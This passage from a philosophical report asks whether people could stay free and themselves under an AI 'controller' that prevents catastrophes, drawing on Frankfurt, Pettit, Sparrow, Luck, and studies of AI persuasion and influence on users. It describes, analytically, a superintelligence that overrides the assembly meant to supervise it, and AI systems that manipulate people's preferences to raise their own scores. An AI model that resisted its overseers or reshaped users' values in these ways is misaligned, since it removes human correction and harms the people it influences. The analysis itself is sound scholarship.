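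The bioethicist John Harris argues in *Moral Blindness* that being good means choosing, for a reason, not to do wrong, rather than merely doing no wrong. He also worries that people could no longer learn from moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu agree that their machine doesn't improve anyone's motives, but reply that people could still learn from lesser wrongs such as tax evasion. They cite Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who asks why people should gain the knowledge of good and evil if it requires the torture of a child. Harris's worry about learning is weakest against a controller that stops only mass killing, since hardly anyone learns right from wrong by attempting mass murder.

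### Being predicted

A controller that knew people well could often forecast what they would do, but this wouldn't by itself make their choices any less their own. Your friend may know from your tastes that you will order the soup, but that knowledge doesn't cause you to order it. Frankfurt makes a similar point with an example in which Black needs to predict what Jones will decide. If Jones's face has always twitched before he chose one option and never before he chose the other, Black can predict the decision, provided that there is some causal connection between the earlier and later stages of deciding. It doesn't follow that the whole history of the world determined the decision.

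A controller could forecast people's choices correctly 99 per cent of the time without those choices being inevitable. Theologians have long debated whether God's foreknowledge would rule out free choice, but that problem is harder because God cannot be mistaken. People could also defy a controller's forecast if they heard it, for instance by ordering salad when it had predicted soup. A controller might therefore have to keep some forecasts secret to keep them accurate.

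Suppose instead that the controller acts on forecasts, stepping in whenever it is 90 per cent sure that someone will decide to build a weapon, and that it judges its own accuracy correctly. One in 10 of the people it stops would have turned back. They lose the chance to make the decision and any credit for it. Black avoids this by waiting until the last moment, but a controller trying to prevent the release of a pathogen may not be able to wait that long. The earlier it acts, the more people it will stop who would have chosen well.

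### Freedom as standing

Suppose Frankfurt is right, and everybody under an idle controller acts of their own free will. In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, a 2013 reply to the God Machine proposal, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that they could still be unfree, because freedom is also a relation between people. The techniques that let the machine redirect a would-be murderer would let it redirect anyone in any decision. He concludes that by removing the freedom to commit terrible acts, the machine removes people's freedom altogether.

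Persson and Savulescu, who devised the machine, compare it to the law. In a passage quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, they argue that nobody is free to commit serious crimes even now, and that the machine only makes impossible what the law forbids. But citizens can change the law. Persson and Savulescu later suggested that an elected assembly could review the machine's borderline rules. Their proposal would permanently forbid some acts, such as killing innocent people, and permanently permit others. If members were about to change either list, the machine would stop them, so it would have power over the body that was supposed to supervise it.

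Whether such power makes people unfree depends on what political freedom is. Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" set the terms of much of the modern debate. Berlin defined *negative liberty*, which this report calls *non-interference*, as the ability to act without obstruction by other people. He contrasted it with *positive liberty*, or being one's own master, which someone can lack because of their own compulsions. If freedom is non-interference, a controller that leaves people alone does not make them less free.

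Philip Pettit, the main contemporary defender of the republican tradition in political philosophy, thinks non-interference leaves something out. ("Republican" here has nothing to do with the American party.) For him, freedom is *non-domination*. One party dominates another to the extent that:

1. it is able to interfere with what the other does,
2. it can do so arbitrarily,
3. this power covers at least some of the choices open to the other.

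The first condition requires only a capacity, so a master who never gives his slave an order still dominates the slave. The third allows domination to be partial. For example, an employer might be able to ruin someone's career but have no say over their religion. A controller that could defeat every challenge would have power over nearly every choice a person could make.

Domination can also change behaviour without any interference. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) cites Pettit's example of a person who showers a belligerent spouse with praise to avoid an outburst. Interference can also occur without domination, as when an alcoholic is grateful to the friend who locks up the drink. In Pettit's image of a row of doors, a person is free only if the doors are open and no doorkeeper can close them at will.

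Whether people under such a controller would be free depends largely on what counts as "arbitrary" interference. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit counted interference as arbitrary if nothing forced it to track the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judged them. He later counted it as arbitrary if the people affected did not control it. Interference by an AI whose design forced it to follow people's own judgements of their interests might not be arbitrary under the earlier definition, but it would be under the later one if people could neither direct nor stop the AI.

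### Why a friendly AI might still be a master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) argues that people should not want this, because humanity would be enslaved even under a friendly AI, just as pets are still owned when their owners are kind.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would be a benevolent dictator even if it interfered only for people's own good. On this view, power is compatible with freedom only if people can contest its decisions and resist the ones that don't serve their interests.

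A more promising answer is that the AI could ask people what they want, listen to their debates and carry out what they decide, which would make it more like an executive than a legislature. Sparrow thinks this answer has some merit but meets only half of the republican requirement that power be "hostage to reason". The government must listen to citizens and justify itself in terms they accept, but citizens must also be able to check it if they are not convinced, ultimately by overthrowing it. Much of the literature assumes that a superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, in which case it would listen only for as long as it chose to.

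Sparrow thinks people would be dominated even by an AI that starts out wanting to serve humanity and never wants to change, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. He thinks human freedom would require that the AI could not act against humanity's interests at all, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to.

Sparrow doubts that making the controller unable to form certain desires would solve the problem. Something with that limit may not be a genuine agent, and so may not be truly intelligent. People probably couldn't impose the limit on a superintelligence anyway, and if they could, they might permanently build in a mistaken idea of their own interests.

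An AI that *never* wants to harm people differs less from one that *cannot* want to than Sparrow's argument requires. If the first has a perfectly stable character, the two behave alike in every situation. Pettit's earlier definition could justify treating them differently, because only the second is forced to track people's interests. On his later definition, neither AI leaves people in control, so people would not be free even under the one that cannot want to harm them.

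Sparrow also uses Pettit's *eyeball test*, which says that free citizens can look one another in the eye because none of them has to grovel to another. Sparrow expects that people could not do this with a superintelligence and would pander to it as cats and dogs do to their owners. They would also find it hard to make plans while worrying about its reaction. This describes life under an unpredictable ruler well, but a controller with a few fixed rules might give people nothing to gain by flattery, and they might plan with more confidence than they do today. The test can also miss hidden power, because people who had never heard of the undetectable enforcer could pass it even though the enforcer dominated them all.

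Sparrow concludes that if AI research might lead to a superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do it. He accepts that there might be circumstances in which humanity should agree to become AI's pet, but he thinks everyone should then recognise the prospect as a threat. He therefore allows that escaping extinction may be worth the loss of freedom, but argues that the loss would still be enormous.

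### Whether software can be a master

For Pettit, only agents can dominate people, and perhaps an AI isn't an agent. Hamilton discusses a 2022 paper, "Rule by Automation", in which Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithmic government could reduce domination. They say that algorithms have no will to impose and leave less room for officials' discretion and for judgements affected by mood, hunger or pride. But they add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, citizens must have equal influence over the officials in charge, or the algorithm may transmit the will of its creators.

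This argument is plausible for an algorithm that applies a settled rule. But a controller has something very much like a will if it plans, interprets vague terms like "threaten" and decides when an emergency has begun. A controller without a will is a tool, and the power-holder dominates people through it. The argument works best for a controller with no power-holder, whose few rules operate as mechanically as gravity. Even then, whoever wrote the rules imposed them on everyone else.

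Frankfurt and Pettit therefore differ on whether it matters that the intervener is an agent. Frankfurt says that even natural forces could replace Black without affecting Jones's responsibility. For Pettit, you can be subject only to an agent, so a mountain range may stop you from travelling without making you its subject.

Republicans usually respond to a dominating institution by reforming it, for example by replacing its officials or narrowing its mandate. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that if an AI dominates because it is so much more capable than its overseers, there may be no institutional fault to correct. The paper contrasts such an AI with independent central banks, which are tolerable partly because legislators can change their mandates and occasionally do. A legal right to overrule a superintelligence would be worth little if people could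 not use it in practice.

This strengthens Sparrow's argument, but it also shows that the argument depends on the AI's power, not just its intelligence. An AI could be far more intelligent than people and still lack the power to resist them, for instance if they controlled its electricity and it had no robots. Many people believe that a superintelligence would find a way round such limits. A controller that already ruled the world would have that power by definition.

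### Luck's reply

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate humanity but doubts that this would be so bad. He sets out Sparrow's argument in four steps:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want to live under domination.
3. If they should not want that, they should not want a friendly superintelligence, because it would dominate them.
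4. So they should hope that nobody ever creates one.

The third step relies on the claim that such an AI could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices. Luck then replaces the AI with a minimal God, who has at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the AI and may never have intervened in the world. Sparrow's reasons all seem to carry over. God's goodness doesn't give people control over God, they can't overthrow God, and they can't look God in the eye as equals. Being unable to want something also doesn't seem to rule out agency, since most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist, so anyone who hopes that God exists has to reject one of its premises.

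Luck rejects the first using two imagined futures. In both, humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to develop new technologies, which make people decadent despite the AI's efforts. To protect its luxury, humanity decides to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. In one future, the AI can't act against humanity's interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against those interests, and it stops the attack. The second future is better, although the AI in it dominates humanity.

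Luck infers that people should want *optimal* freedom rather than maximal freedom. Optimal freedom is the most freedom people can have while something has the power to interfere with them but would use it only when that was right. The interference would also have to prevent harm that outweighs the freedom it takes away. For example, it would be wrong to override a parent who scolds a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop one who burns a child with a cigarette.

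The comparison with God is a problem for people who want God to exist, but a republican can accept the conclusion. The writer Christopher Hitchens did so when he objected to God as a "celestial dictatorship". The two cases also differ in practice, because people can decide whether to build a superintelligence but not whether God exists. And God is perfectly good by definition in Luck's argument, whereas people would have to find out whether an AI was good, and a great deal would be at stake if they were wrong.

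The two futures show that people should not want a power that helps them commit every atrocity they choose. But they show this only because humanity has unchecked power over the aliens, which is what Pettit objects to. Anything that could restrain humanity would help, including a coalition of other civilisations or an AI that also answered to the aliens, so the example doesn't show that the restraint has to come from something nobody can control. The reader also knows that the AI is right, but the people in the story would see a machine overriding their considered decision whether the AI was right or wrong.

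Optimal freedom also depends on the character of whoever holds the power. A slave would be optimally free if the master were wise enough to interfere only when it was right to, and republicans developed their account of freedom largely to resist that conclusion. It is clearer to say that the slave is unfree but well treated. Luck could agree, since his main point is that some unfreedom may be acceptable. But then he has given people under a good controller a reason to mind less about being unfree, without showing that they would be free.

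Luck uses an analogy with parenting only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, because removing that power would deprive children of adequate care and intimacy. She adds that the arrangement should be the least dominating one available. Luck admits that children are vulnerable in ways adults are not, and he does not claim that humanity is too immature to govern itself.

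Parents' power over their children can be justified, but mostly for reasons that don't apply to an AI controller. Children grow up, so the gap in ability closes and the parents' power ends, whereas the gap between people and a superintelligence would probably widen. Parents also answer to other adults and to courts, which can remove a child from a cruel home. Gheaus's standard would also count against a single controller if several independent powers could prevent the same catastrophes with less domination.

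Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate people. He says only that if developing one would be bad, it would not be because people would lose their freedom to it.

### Whether non-domination is the right standard

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject Pettit's account altogether. They think that freedom as non-interference can explain what is wrong with the kind master. On their view, a person's freedom depends on which combinations of actions the person can perform, and on how likely others are to prevent them. The master's slave can speak freely or avoid a beating, but perhaps not both. If there is no chance that the master will interfere, the slave loses much less freedom than Pettit claims. Kramer imagines a gentle giant, strong and clever enough to enslave his whole community, who only wants solitude and goes to live in a cave.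 Kramer finds it implausible that the giant makes his neighbours unfree merely by existing.

A controller that never acted would be much like the giant. On this view, its effect on freedom depends partly on how likely it is to change. Suppose each person has a 1 per cent chance per year of suffering a serious crime, and a controller would prevent all such crimes. Over 50 years, it would prevent an average of half a crime per person. If it also had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of becoming a tyrant, the chance of tyranny within 50 years would be about 5 per cent. People would lose freedom overall if tyranny took more than about 10 times as much freedom from each of them as one crime does. It easily might, since a tyrant could control every part of their lives for decades. So even a person who cares only about interference has reason to fear an unchecked controller.

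Pettit answers that freedom can't depend only on how likely interference is. If it did, a slave could become freer by flattering the master, and it seems wrong to call that liberation. This reply is strong against masters who respond to flattery, but weaker against a controller that ignores it, or against the giant, whose neighbours don't have to flatter him.

Thomas Simpson raises a different problem in "The Impossibility of Republican Freedom". Citizens are safe from a powerful agent only if enough people would band together to restrain it. But those people could also band together against any citizen, and nobody could stop them. Niko Kolodny likewise argues that people always have the power to combine against any one person, so non-domination requires something no society can provide. He thinks the real complaint is being another person's inferior.

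Republicans can reply that people who could combine, but haven't, are not yet an agent with power over anyone. Whether or not this reply succeeds in general, a crowd does differ from a controller. Millions of people would have to find one another, agree and act before they could oppress somebody, and many might refuse, whereas a controller could do it at once. Simpson's objection may show that nobody can be perfectly free, but people could still be much less free under a controller than in a crowd.

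Kolodny's view is less clearly an objection to a controller. If the problem is being beneath another *person*, an AI that no human controlled might not make anyone an inferior. But a controller that obeyed a president would put everyone else beneath the president.

### Three controllers compared

Suppose a chemist runs a pesticide laboratory and belongs to an unpopular religious sect. She doesn't want to make a nerve agent. She might live under any of three equally intelligent controllers.

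The first controller could stop anyone from doing anything but never acts. The second has the same power but uses it only against weapons of mass destruction. The third also polices these weapons, but a majority of citizens can overrule it, and the override works in practice. The citizens are then the power-holder, and any supreme power consists of them and the controller together. Suppose the second and third controllers each mistake the chemist's laboratory for a weapons plant and close it.

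| Account of freedom | Never acts | Polices only weapons | Polices weapons, but citizens can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility (Frankfurt) | She deserves full credit for not making the nerve agent | The same, because her decision was her own | The same |
| Ability to decide otherwise (Frankfurt's critics) | She has it | She has it, though she could not carry out a decision to make the agent | The same |
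| Non-interference (Berlin) | The controller takes nothing from her, but a poisoner might | She is safer from poisoners but loses her laboratory | The same until citizens reopen it |
| Probable interference (Carter, Kramer) | Depends on the chance that it starts to act | Depends on its errors and the chance that it extends its rules | Depends also on what majorities are likely to do |
| Non-domination (Pettit) | Unfree | Unfree | Free only if she shares in the control and can contest the decision |
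| Standing as an equal (Kolodny) | Depends on whether the AI counts as a superior | The same | An equal, if citizens have an equal say |
| Optimal freedom (Luck) | Fails if it stands by when it ought to act | Satisfied only if it interferes rightly, and this closure is a mistake | Better when citizens correct a mistake, worse when they make one |

Free will barely distinguishes the three controllers, so showing that people would still make their own choices does little to support the hopeful claim. The main disagreement is about political freedom. On Berlin's account, people could be freer under the second controller than under the first, because a poisoner interferes with people too. On Pettit's account, they would be equally free under both, even though one controller might save millions of lives and the other would save nobody. This seems right if the question is only how free people are,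 but it means non-domination can't be the only thing that matters in choosing between the two.

Of the three controllers, only the third could leave the chemist free in Pettit's sense, and the vote isn't enough to ensure it. A majority that disliked her sect could reopen every other laboratory closed by mistake and leave hers shut. It might even order the controller to close her place of worship. Pettit would say she needs ways to challenge decisions without having to win a vote, and the controller would have to be unable to ignore those challenges.

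## Whether people could remain who they are

A controller could leave people free to choose and still change what they want. A promise to respect people's identity would presumably forbid this, but how it restricted the controller would depend on whether "identity" meant a person's continuing psychology, their control over their own mind, or their community's way of life.

### What identity could mean

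The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known account of psychological continuity in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Memories connect you to the person you were yesterday, as do the intentions, beliefs, desires and traits you have kept. Parfit counted two days as strongly connected if they share at least half as many of these links as nearly everybody has from one day to the next. Most of the links disappear over decades, but the strong connections form overlapping chains, and your psychology is continuous as long as no chain breaks. A controller that respected continuity could not erase people's memories or rebuild their characters overnight.

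The controller could still change almost anything about you if it did so slowly, though. Suppose it replaced 1 per cent of your remaining original desires and traits every month. You would be strongly connected to yourself from each day to the next, but you would have only about 30 per cent of the originals after 10 years and 3 per cent after 30. Ordinary life can change people this much too, and few 70-year-olds want what they wanted at 10. So if it is wrong for the controller to change people slowly, the reason must be who causes the change and how, which continuity alone doesn't capture.

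*Mental integrity* comes closer. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a right to physical and mental integrity, and in 2017 the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed extending it to cover devices that alter people's brains. A controller that respected mental integrity would not change anybody's thoughts, desires or moods without their consent, either by acting on the brain or by using tricks that bypass their judgement. Persson and Savulescu's God Machine would violate this right every time it reversed a person's decision. It is harder to say which ordinary influences count as tricks, since even an honest explanation of the controller's rules might change what people want.

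A community can also lose its way of life while its members keep their memories and their sanity. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear discusses the Crow, a people of the North American plains who built much of their life around hunting buffalo and fighting rival tribes. In the late 19th century the buffalo disappeared, the Crow moved to a reservation, and the United States government stopped the fighting. Their chief Plenty Coups later said of that time, "After this nothing happened." Lear interprets this to mean that the acts the Crow had used to show courage no longer made sense.

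A controller that suppressed violence would also suppress any way of life that depended on war. Most people would probably accept that, but it means even a controller that only kept the peace would favour some ways of life over others. If it also tried to preserve communities, it might have to keep outside ideas away from them by controlling what their members read and hear. Protecting a community's identity could then violate its members' mental integrity.

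### How to change people without force

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster described one way people's wants can change. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster called the result an *adaptive preference*, meaning that a person comes to want only what they can get, without intending or noticing the change. He distinguished this from deliberately training yourself to want less.

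Suppose a controller banned travel beyond the solar system. Some people would resent the ban at first, but their grandchildren might never think about it. If researchers surveyed people then, almost everyone would say they were content, and the ban would appear harmless.

Elster noted that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when people's options change back, whereas people don't usually unlearn what they have learned. A controller could therefore lift a ban in one region to see whether the old wish returned. It could hardly test a ban on engineered pathogens this way. The test also works badly after several generations, because the people alive by then never had the wish.

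An AI might also change what people want because this helps it achieve its goal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this mathematically. In the standard model, a function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) scores each step in which action *a* turns situation *s* into *s*′, and the AI picks the course of action with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues replace *R* with *R*_θ, where θ stands for the person's state of mind. The AI's actions can change θ, which changes the scores.

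In one example from the paper, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. If the AI maximises the scores Bob gives at each step and plans at least three steps ahead, it will convert him even without any hostility towards him, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than it would get by leaving him alone. The paper argues that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a goal of this kind, since each click comes from users as they are at that moment.

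AI would have practical advantages in doing this. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI can write many replies and send only the most persuasive one, never gets tired, and can learn from conversations with far more people than any human could meet.

A controller that tried to use as little force as possible would have an extra motive to change what people want, because it would have fewer people to stop if fewer wanted to do something forbidden. If it counted only blocked acts as interference, it could record no interference at all by making sure that nobody wanted to do anything it would block. A limit on force therefore needs to come with a limit on influence, or it may encourage the controller to manipulate people.

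### Six, nine and two

Suppose Mara restores old boats and rates her life 6 out of 10. The controller could leave her alone, or it could spend a year steering her tastes towards virtual games, which it can supply without limit. Afterwards she would rate her life 9, but if you described that life to her now, she would rate it 2.

An instruction to satisfy Mara's preferences doesn't settle what the controller should do. If it goes by her present standards, it should leave her alone, because 6 is higher than 2. If it goes by how satisfied she ends up, it should change her, because 9 is higher than 6. If it adds up the scores she would give each year, the answer depends on how many years it counts. Suppose she scores the year of steering 2 and every later year 9. After *n* years, changing her yields 2 + 9(*n* − 1), and leaving her alone yields 6*n*. Leaving her alone gives the higher total after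 two years, 12 to 11, but changing her does after three, 20 to 18. A controller that added up scores this way and expected to govern for centuries would have a strong reason to change her.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose scores should count. Applied to Mara, they give these results:

| Whose scores count | Result for Mara | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | Leave her alone | Holds people to wishes they may outgrow |
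| The person at the end | Change her | Permits any manipulation that leaves people pleased |
| The person at each moment | Change her, if the controller plans three or more years ahead | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Leave her alone | Allows manipulation that pays off at once, and prevents useful planning |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | Leave her alone, if she would have kept her tastes | Gives up on helping people to improve on that |
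| The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how their tastes develop | Leave her alone | May leave the AI almost nothing it can do |
| An approved standard | Depends on the standard | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every self the AI could bring about, all of whom must like the plan at least as much as inaction | Leave her alone, because her present self objects | May permit only inaction |

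An AI that follows a person's original wishes can still change that person for the worse. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if an AI motivates him to become one, he will come to hate being one. An AI that follows his original wishes will motivate him to become a poet and keep him one, however miserable he is.

Two of the rules also require the controller to know how a person's tastes would have developed without it. Researchers might estimate this for a chatbot by studying people who don't use one, but they couldn't do the same for a world controller after a generation or two, because everyone alive would have grown up under it.

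Another problem with adding scores together is that a change in a person's tastes can change how generously they score. If a drug made Mara rate everything 10, any rule that counted her later scores would favour the drug.

The last rule in the table looks the most suitable for a controller that is meant to hold back. It would let the controller teach Mara a better way to restore boats if every version of her would welcome that. But if the controller could turn somebody into a fanatic, the fanatic's objections would count too, and they might rule out every harmless improvement. The controller also couldn't use the rule to decide when to stop a pathogen, since the person planning to release it would object.

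Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definitive rule exists, but they are cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without one. That is more reassuring about a friend than about a controller, since you can ignore a friend who gets it wrong.

Another approach is to consider how a change comes about instead of comparing scores. Consent is the obvious requirement, but a person's earlier and later wishes can conflict, as in a case Parfit describes. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in several years. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, and only his wife can revoke it. He makes her promise never to do so, even if he later asks her to. When he does ask, in middle age, she must either override his present wishes or break the promise she made to his younger self.

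A reasonable rule would be that the controller may change an adult like Mara only if she agrees in advance, knowing how it would make the change, and has a practical way to reverse it afterwards. The steering breaks this rule because she would refuse it. The rule is imperfect because people can't fully know beforehand what it is like to have different values, and the new Mara might never want to go back. It also doesn't cover young children, who can't give informed consent.

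### Whether extrapolated wishes are still yours

Carroll and colleagues list Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as an approved standard of the kind in the table. It would go by what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The wishes Mara would have under those conditions may no longer be her own, even though following them might seem to protect her from a change she would regret on reflection.

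Fred asks for the wrong box because he is mistaken about where the diamond is. His case is easy because correcting the mistake doesn't change his aim. But suppose a nun has devoted her life to God, and the AI calculates that she would lose her faith if she knew more history and philosophy. Correcting her beliefs would remove her central aim. If the controller closed her convent for her own good, it would be strange to say that it was carrying out her wishes.

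The philosopher Peter Railton suggested a better way to use such a calculation, which is to ask what the better-informed version of you would want for you as you actually are. The nun's informed self might be an atheist and still want her to stay in the convent, where she has her friends and is happy. This avoids the crudest mistakes, but Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that learning so much could change what a person cares about, and that the actual person might have no good reason to accept the informed version's advice.

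The order in which the AI imagines people learning things could also affect what they conclude. Ten formative books can be read in more than 3.6 million orders. If nearly all of these orders led the nun to the same conclusion, that would be some evidence that the conclusion came from her. If they led to many different conclusions, whoever designed the procedure would be choosing among them. Under Yudkowsky's method, such a spread of conclusions would be a reason for the AI to hold back.

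The more the AI has to alter to reach an extrapolated wish, the less fully that wish belongs to the person. It would be much safer for a controller to consult such wishes before allowing something irreversible than to use them as a target for changing people, because consulting them would at least leave those people as they are.

### Dependence and purpose

Even if a controller didn't change what people want, it might leave them with nothing worth doing. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world", where technology can do practically everything better than people. Losing their jobs would be the milder problem, because people could still exercise, study and raise children. But a pill might replace exercise, a device might install knowledge, and a robot might be a better parent, so effort would seem to have no practical point.

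Bostrom thinks much could survive this, including pleasure, rich experiences and activities that people value for their own sake. People could also set themselves artificial goals, as they do in games. Some goals come from relationships and traditions, and a machine can't take these over. If you promised your grandmother that you would tend her garden yourself, a robot can't keep the promise for you. But if the controller made people want certain goals, it would be shaping their desires again.

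Yudkowsky took up the same problem in his "Fun Theory" posts, a series he finished in 2009. He argued that a good life includes real challenges and that people need to see their own choices make a difference. An AI that fixed each person's life directly would undermine both, so he again favoured background rules. He warned that even offering someone an option can hurt them if it is too tempting to resist. He also worried that people would become minor characters in a world run by superior minds, and this was one reason he wanted an AI that isn't a person.

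*Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea* (Palladium magazine, 2023) argues more broadly that the idea of a benevolent, godlike AI rests on faulty assumptions about people, agency and values. According to passages quoted in a LessWrong discussion opened by the pseudonymous user the gears to ascension (2023), the essay warns against trying to save humanity on the assumption that "humans essentially suck". It recommends AI that helps people understand themselves and their motives. A commenter, Viliam, replied that a ruler AI could prevent murder and torture and otherwise let people do as they wished. He added that even if all the essay's readers decided not to use AI to rule, other people still could.

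The best reply to the worry about purpose is that a single controller isn't the main cause, since machines that do everything better than people could also exist in a world of competing companies and states. A gatekeeper that only blocked rival superintelligences would leave people more to do than competing AI companies might. People also don't seem to need to be the best at something to care about it. Millions still play chess, though a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

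That reply doesn't deal with dependence. After 50 years under a controller, almost everyone who had inspected an arsenal or contained an epidemic without its help would have retired or died. People could keep practising, as airline pilots practise flying by hand, but drills are a poor substitute for being responsible for the real work. Some people would also mind that humanity no longer protected itself, even if they had plenty to do. The controller could give people back part of that responsibility only by accepting a greater risk of catastrophe.

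### Evidence on persuasion

Current AI systems can change people's opinions, at least for a while. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 online participants for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In three of them, each participant rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

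Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. After eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

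The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were very bad at noticing which claims were false. So if a rule allowed a controller to argue with people but not to deceive them, those people would find it hard to enforce.

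The effects mostly faded. Five to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months.

A short conversation about one policy is very different from rebuilding somebody's character, but a controller could talk to people for decades and keep them from hearing anyone else. If each conversation moved a person a lasting 1.9 points and the effects added up, 20 conversations would move them 38 points. Nobody has shown that the effects add up, and they may not. It is also unclear how much a controller would gain from knowing each person well. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that one experiment found messages tailored to people's psychology significantly more persuasive, while a larger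 set found only small effects.

### Evidence from everyday use

People sometimes hand over their judgement even when nobody tries to persuade them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt the AI's moral judgements in place of their own, or act against their own values.

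Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in about one conversation in 2,100, and to have acted in ways that didn't fit their values in about one in 5,600. Some in the second group had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

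These figures are probably underestimates, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, and users may not have noticed the harm or returned to report it. But the classifier made mistakes, and "potential" doesn't mean anything went wrong.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems. This was true even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but not when they regretted something they had done. A controller that judged itself by people's approval could therefore miss changes people didn't notice, as with Mara's 9. The study can't show how people would respond to an AI they couldn't avoid, because everyone in it had chosen to use Claude and could stop.

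*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 25 AI models support people's ability to shape their own lives. It used 500 questions for each of six behaviours, and another AI scored the answers.

| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Avoids manipulating the user's values | 42.1% |
| Corrects misinformation | 39.6% |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
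| Encourages learning | 33.5% |
| Maintains social boundaries | 33.0% |
| Asks clarifying questions | 24.2% |

Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, where they averaged 25.1 per cent. To test this, the researchers invented users with odd values, such as a fondness for palindromes, who had to choose between those values and something like money. A model scored well if it accepted the odd value and badly if it steered the user towards the alternative, though some of that steering was arguably good advice.

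Newer models don't always score higher. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 per cent on maintaining social boundaries, such as declining to act as a user's partner or financial adviser, but Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent. So developers can't assume that a more capable controller would support people's agency. The benchmark supports few other conclusions, because each test was a single exchange that an AI had written, people disagreed considerably about how to score the answers, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

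### Evidence on uniformity

If everybody relied on the same AI, people and communities might become more alike without anyone trying to change them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave AI models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were on a scale where near-identical texts score close to 1. In 79 per cent of model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two models wrote the same one.

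Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined this result and found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8, because both answered the same request. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request does not explain all of their similarity. But Jiang and colleagues had not measured how similar people's answers would be, and without that comparison nobody can tell whether AI is unusually uniform.

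The newer study did find that when 15 models wrote 750 metaphors about time, about 80 per cent compared it to a river. Time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics tested, and changing the prompt made answers more diverse.

Neither study measured whether the people who read these answers became more alike. A controller that gave everyone the same advice for generations might well make them more alike, but competing AI systems might too if they were as similar as Jiang and colleagues report. A controller could also be built to encourage variety, though it would then be deciding how different people should be.

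## Whether the governed could hold the controller to account

A controller might close the wrong laboratory or slowly change what people want, and the people under it would need a way to discover this and correct it. The usual argument that they could do without such a safeguard is that a sufficiently wise AI would make fewer mistakes than anyone they appointed to check it.

### Whether the ablest should rule

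Plato thought the wise should govern, because ruling is a skill that most people lack. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this *guardianship*. Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* summarises Dahl's objections that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than anyone could have in practice, and that no identifiable group has shown itself competent to rule everybody else. Dahl applied the argument to nuclear weapons in a 1985 book. Specialists know far more than voters about missiles, but deciding how much risk of war to accept is partly a moral judgement, and knowing about missiles doesn't make anyone better at moral judgement.

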